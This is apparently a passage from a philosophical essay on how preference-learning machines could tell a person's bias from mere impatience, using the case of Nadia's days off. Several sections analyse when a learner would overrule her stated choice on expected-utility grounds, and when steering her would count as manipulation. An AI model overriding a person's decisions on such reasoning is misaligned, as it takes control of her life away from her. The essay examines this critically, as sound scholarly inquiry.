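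But people who define preference by different standards may just be using the word differently. A thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth suggests how to tell whether they are. In it, people on another planet use "good" for something other than what we use it for, yet most readers still feel that we and they would be disagreeing about what is good. The philosopher Derek Baker reports that similar thought experiments about "meaning" don't produce this reaction, and he takes this as a sign that the concept of meaning is not normative.

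To try the test on "mistake", suppose one team of engineers uses the word for any choice that gives a person less over her whole life, and another uses it for any choice she would take back beforehand. They agree on all the facts about Nadia. If they were only writing a dictionary, they could settle their disagreement by using two different words. That wouldn't work if they were building a machine to book her days off, because one team would want it to book two days next month and the other would want it to book one day now. They would disagree about what the machine should do, which is a normative disagreement in the strongest sense.

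### What could decide the matter

Someone who thinks a non-normative fact decides Nadia's case will treat it as a question for further research. Suppose the fact is what she would choose beforehand after a calm review. The learner should then estimate that choice, and will presumably find that she still wants the single day. It may overrule what she says only if it has evidence that she would take it back. This rule is attractive because it gives the learner something to measure and protects Nadia from other people's ideas about how to live. Its weakness is that somebody had to choose the January review over the July one. If they chose it because it *ought* to count, a norm has decided the case. To avoid this, defenders need another reason, such as that people's advance reviews best explain how they act across many situations.

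Others think that only a norm of rationality can settle the question. Ralph Wedgwood holds a similar view about thoughts. He thinks that only a person's rational dispositions determine what her thoughts are about, and that rationality is itself normative. On this view, the learner needs a correct theory of rationality before it can interpret Nadia's choices. If the theory is wrong, watching her for another year won't correct it, because both accounts in the table predict the same choices for that year. Worse, a learner with a mistaken theory would treat her protests as more evidence of bias.

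The designers may be unsure which theory is correct. Suppose they think there is a 70 per cent chance that rationality permits Nadia's impatience and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't. Booking the single day loses nothing if she is impatient and 1 unit of utility if she is biased, so the expected loss is 0.3. Booking the two days loses 0.2 if she is impatient and nothing if she is biased, so the expected loss is 0.14. A learner that maximises expected utility will therefore overrule her, even though, on these probabilities, she is probably not making a mistake. It will do so whenever the probability it assigns to bias is above one in six.

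This result should worry anyone who wants machines to respect what people say. It depends partly on giving a day off this month the same utility in both accounts, and her choices do not require that. It also ignores that she might hate having a machine reverse her decisions. If that bothers her as much as losing half a day off this month, the expected loss from overruling her rises to 0.64, and the learner should book the single day. But the designers would have to account for this dislike, because a learner that inferred her utilities only from which days she takes would have no evidence of it.

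Forbidding the learner to override people's preferences doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates or overrides someone's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her reward function very badly. Suppose a machine steers Nadia towards more jobs with offers like her employer's. If she is biased, the machine is exploiting her, but if she is merely impatient, it is finding her jobs where she can have what she wants. The definition may be right, but we can't apply it until we know whether she is biased or impatient.

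A third possibility is that whether a choice is a mistake is sometimes indeterminate. If a choice can be a mistake only by standards that nearly everyone shares, the shopper still makes mistakes in dim light, but there may be no fact about whether Nadia is impatient or biased.

In that case, a 30 per cent chance that she is biased makes no sense, because there is no fact for the learner to be uncertain about. The learner needs a rule for cases without an answer, which could be to do what she says, or to show her both options with the yearly totals and let her pick. The reason for such a rule would be that people should run their own lives, which is a claim about what the designers ought to do, not a discovery about Nadia. Some philosophers, including Christopher Gauker, think that statements about meaning work as proposals for how to use a word, and that adopting them can remove an indeterminacy.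 A friend who tells Nadia "you keep making a mistake" might also be making a proposal. If Nadia accepted it and started to care more about next month, her choices of the single day from then on would be mistakes, but that wouldn't make her earlier choices mistakes.

Finally, facts about preference may be irreducible. In 1989 Boghossian argued that there are real facts about what people mean, but that we can't reduce them to facts of another sort. In 2005 he still thought that facts about content seemed irreducible, though he said this was not because they were normative. On the corresponding view of preferences, Nadia really does prefer one option, but no collection of facts about her choices, reviews or history amounts to that preference.

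A learner could still have evidence about an irreducible preference. People usually know what they mean without inferring it from their behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Crispin Wright thinks any account of meaning has to explain this. If people know their preferences in a similar way, the learner should treat what Nadia says as its best evidence and overrule her only on very strong grounds. It is less clear what those grounds could be, because no formula connects other evidence to what she prefers. This approach also wouldn't help with the smoker, who sounds equally sure each time she changes her mind.
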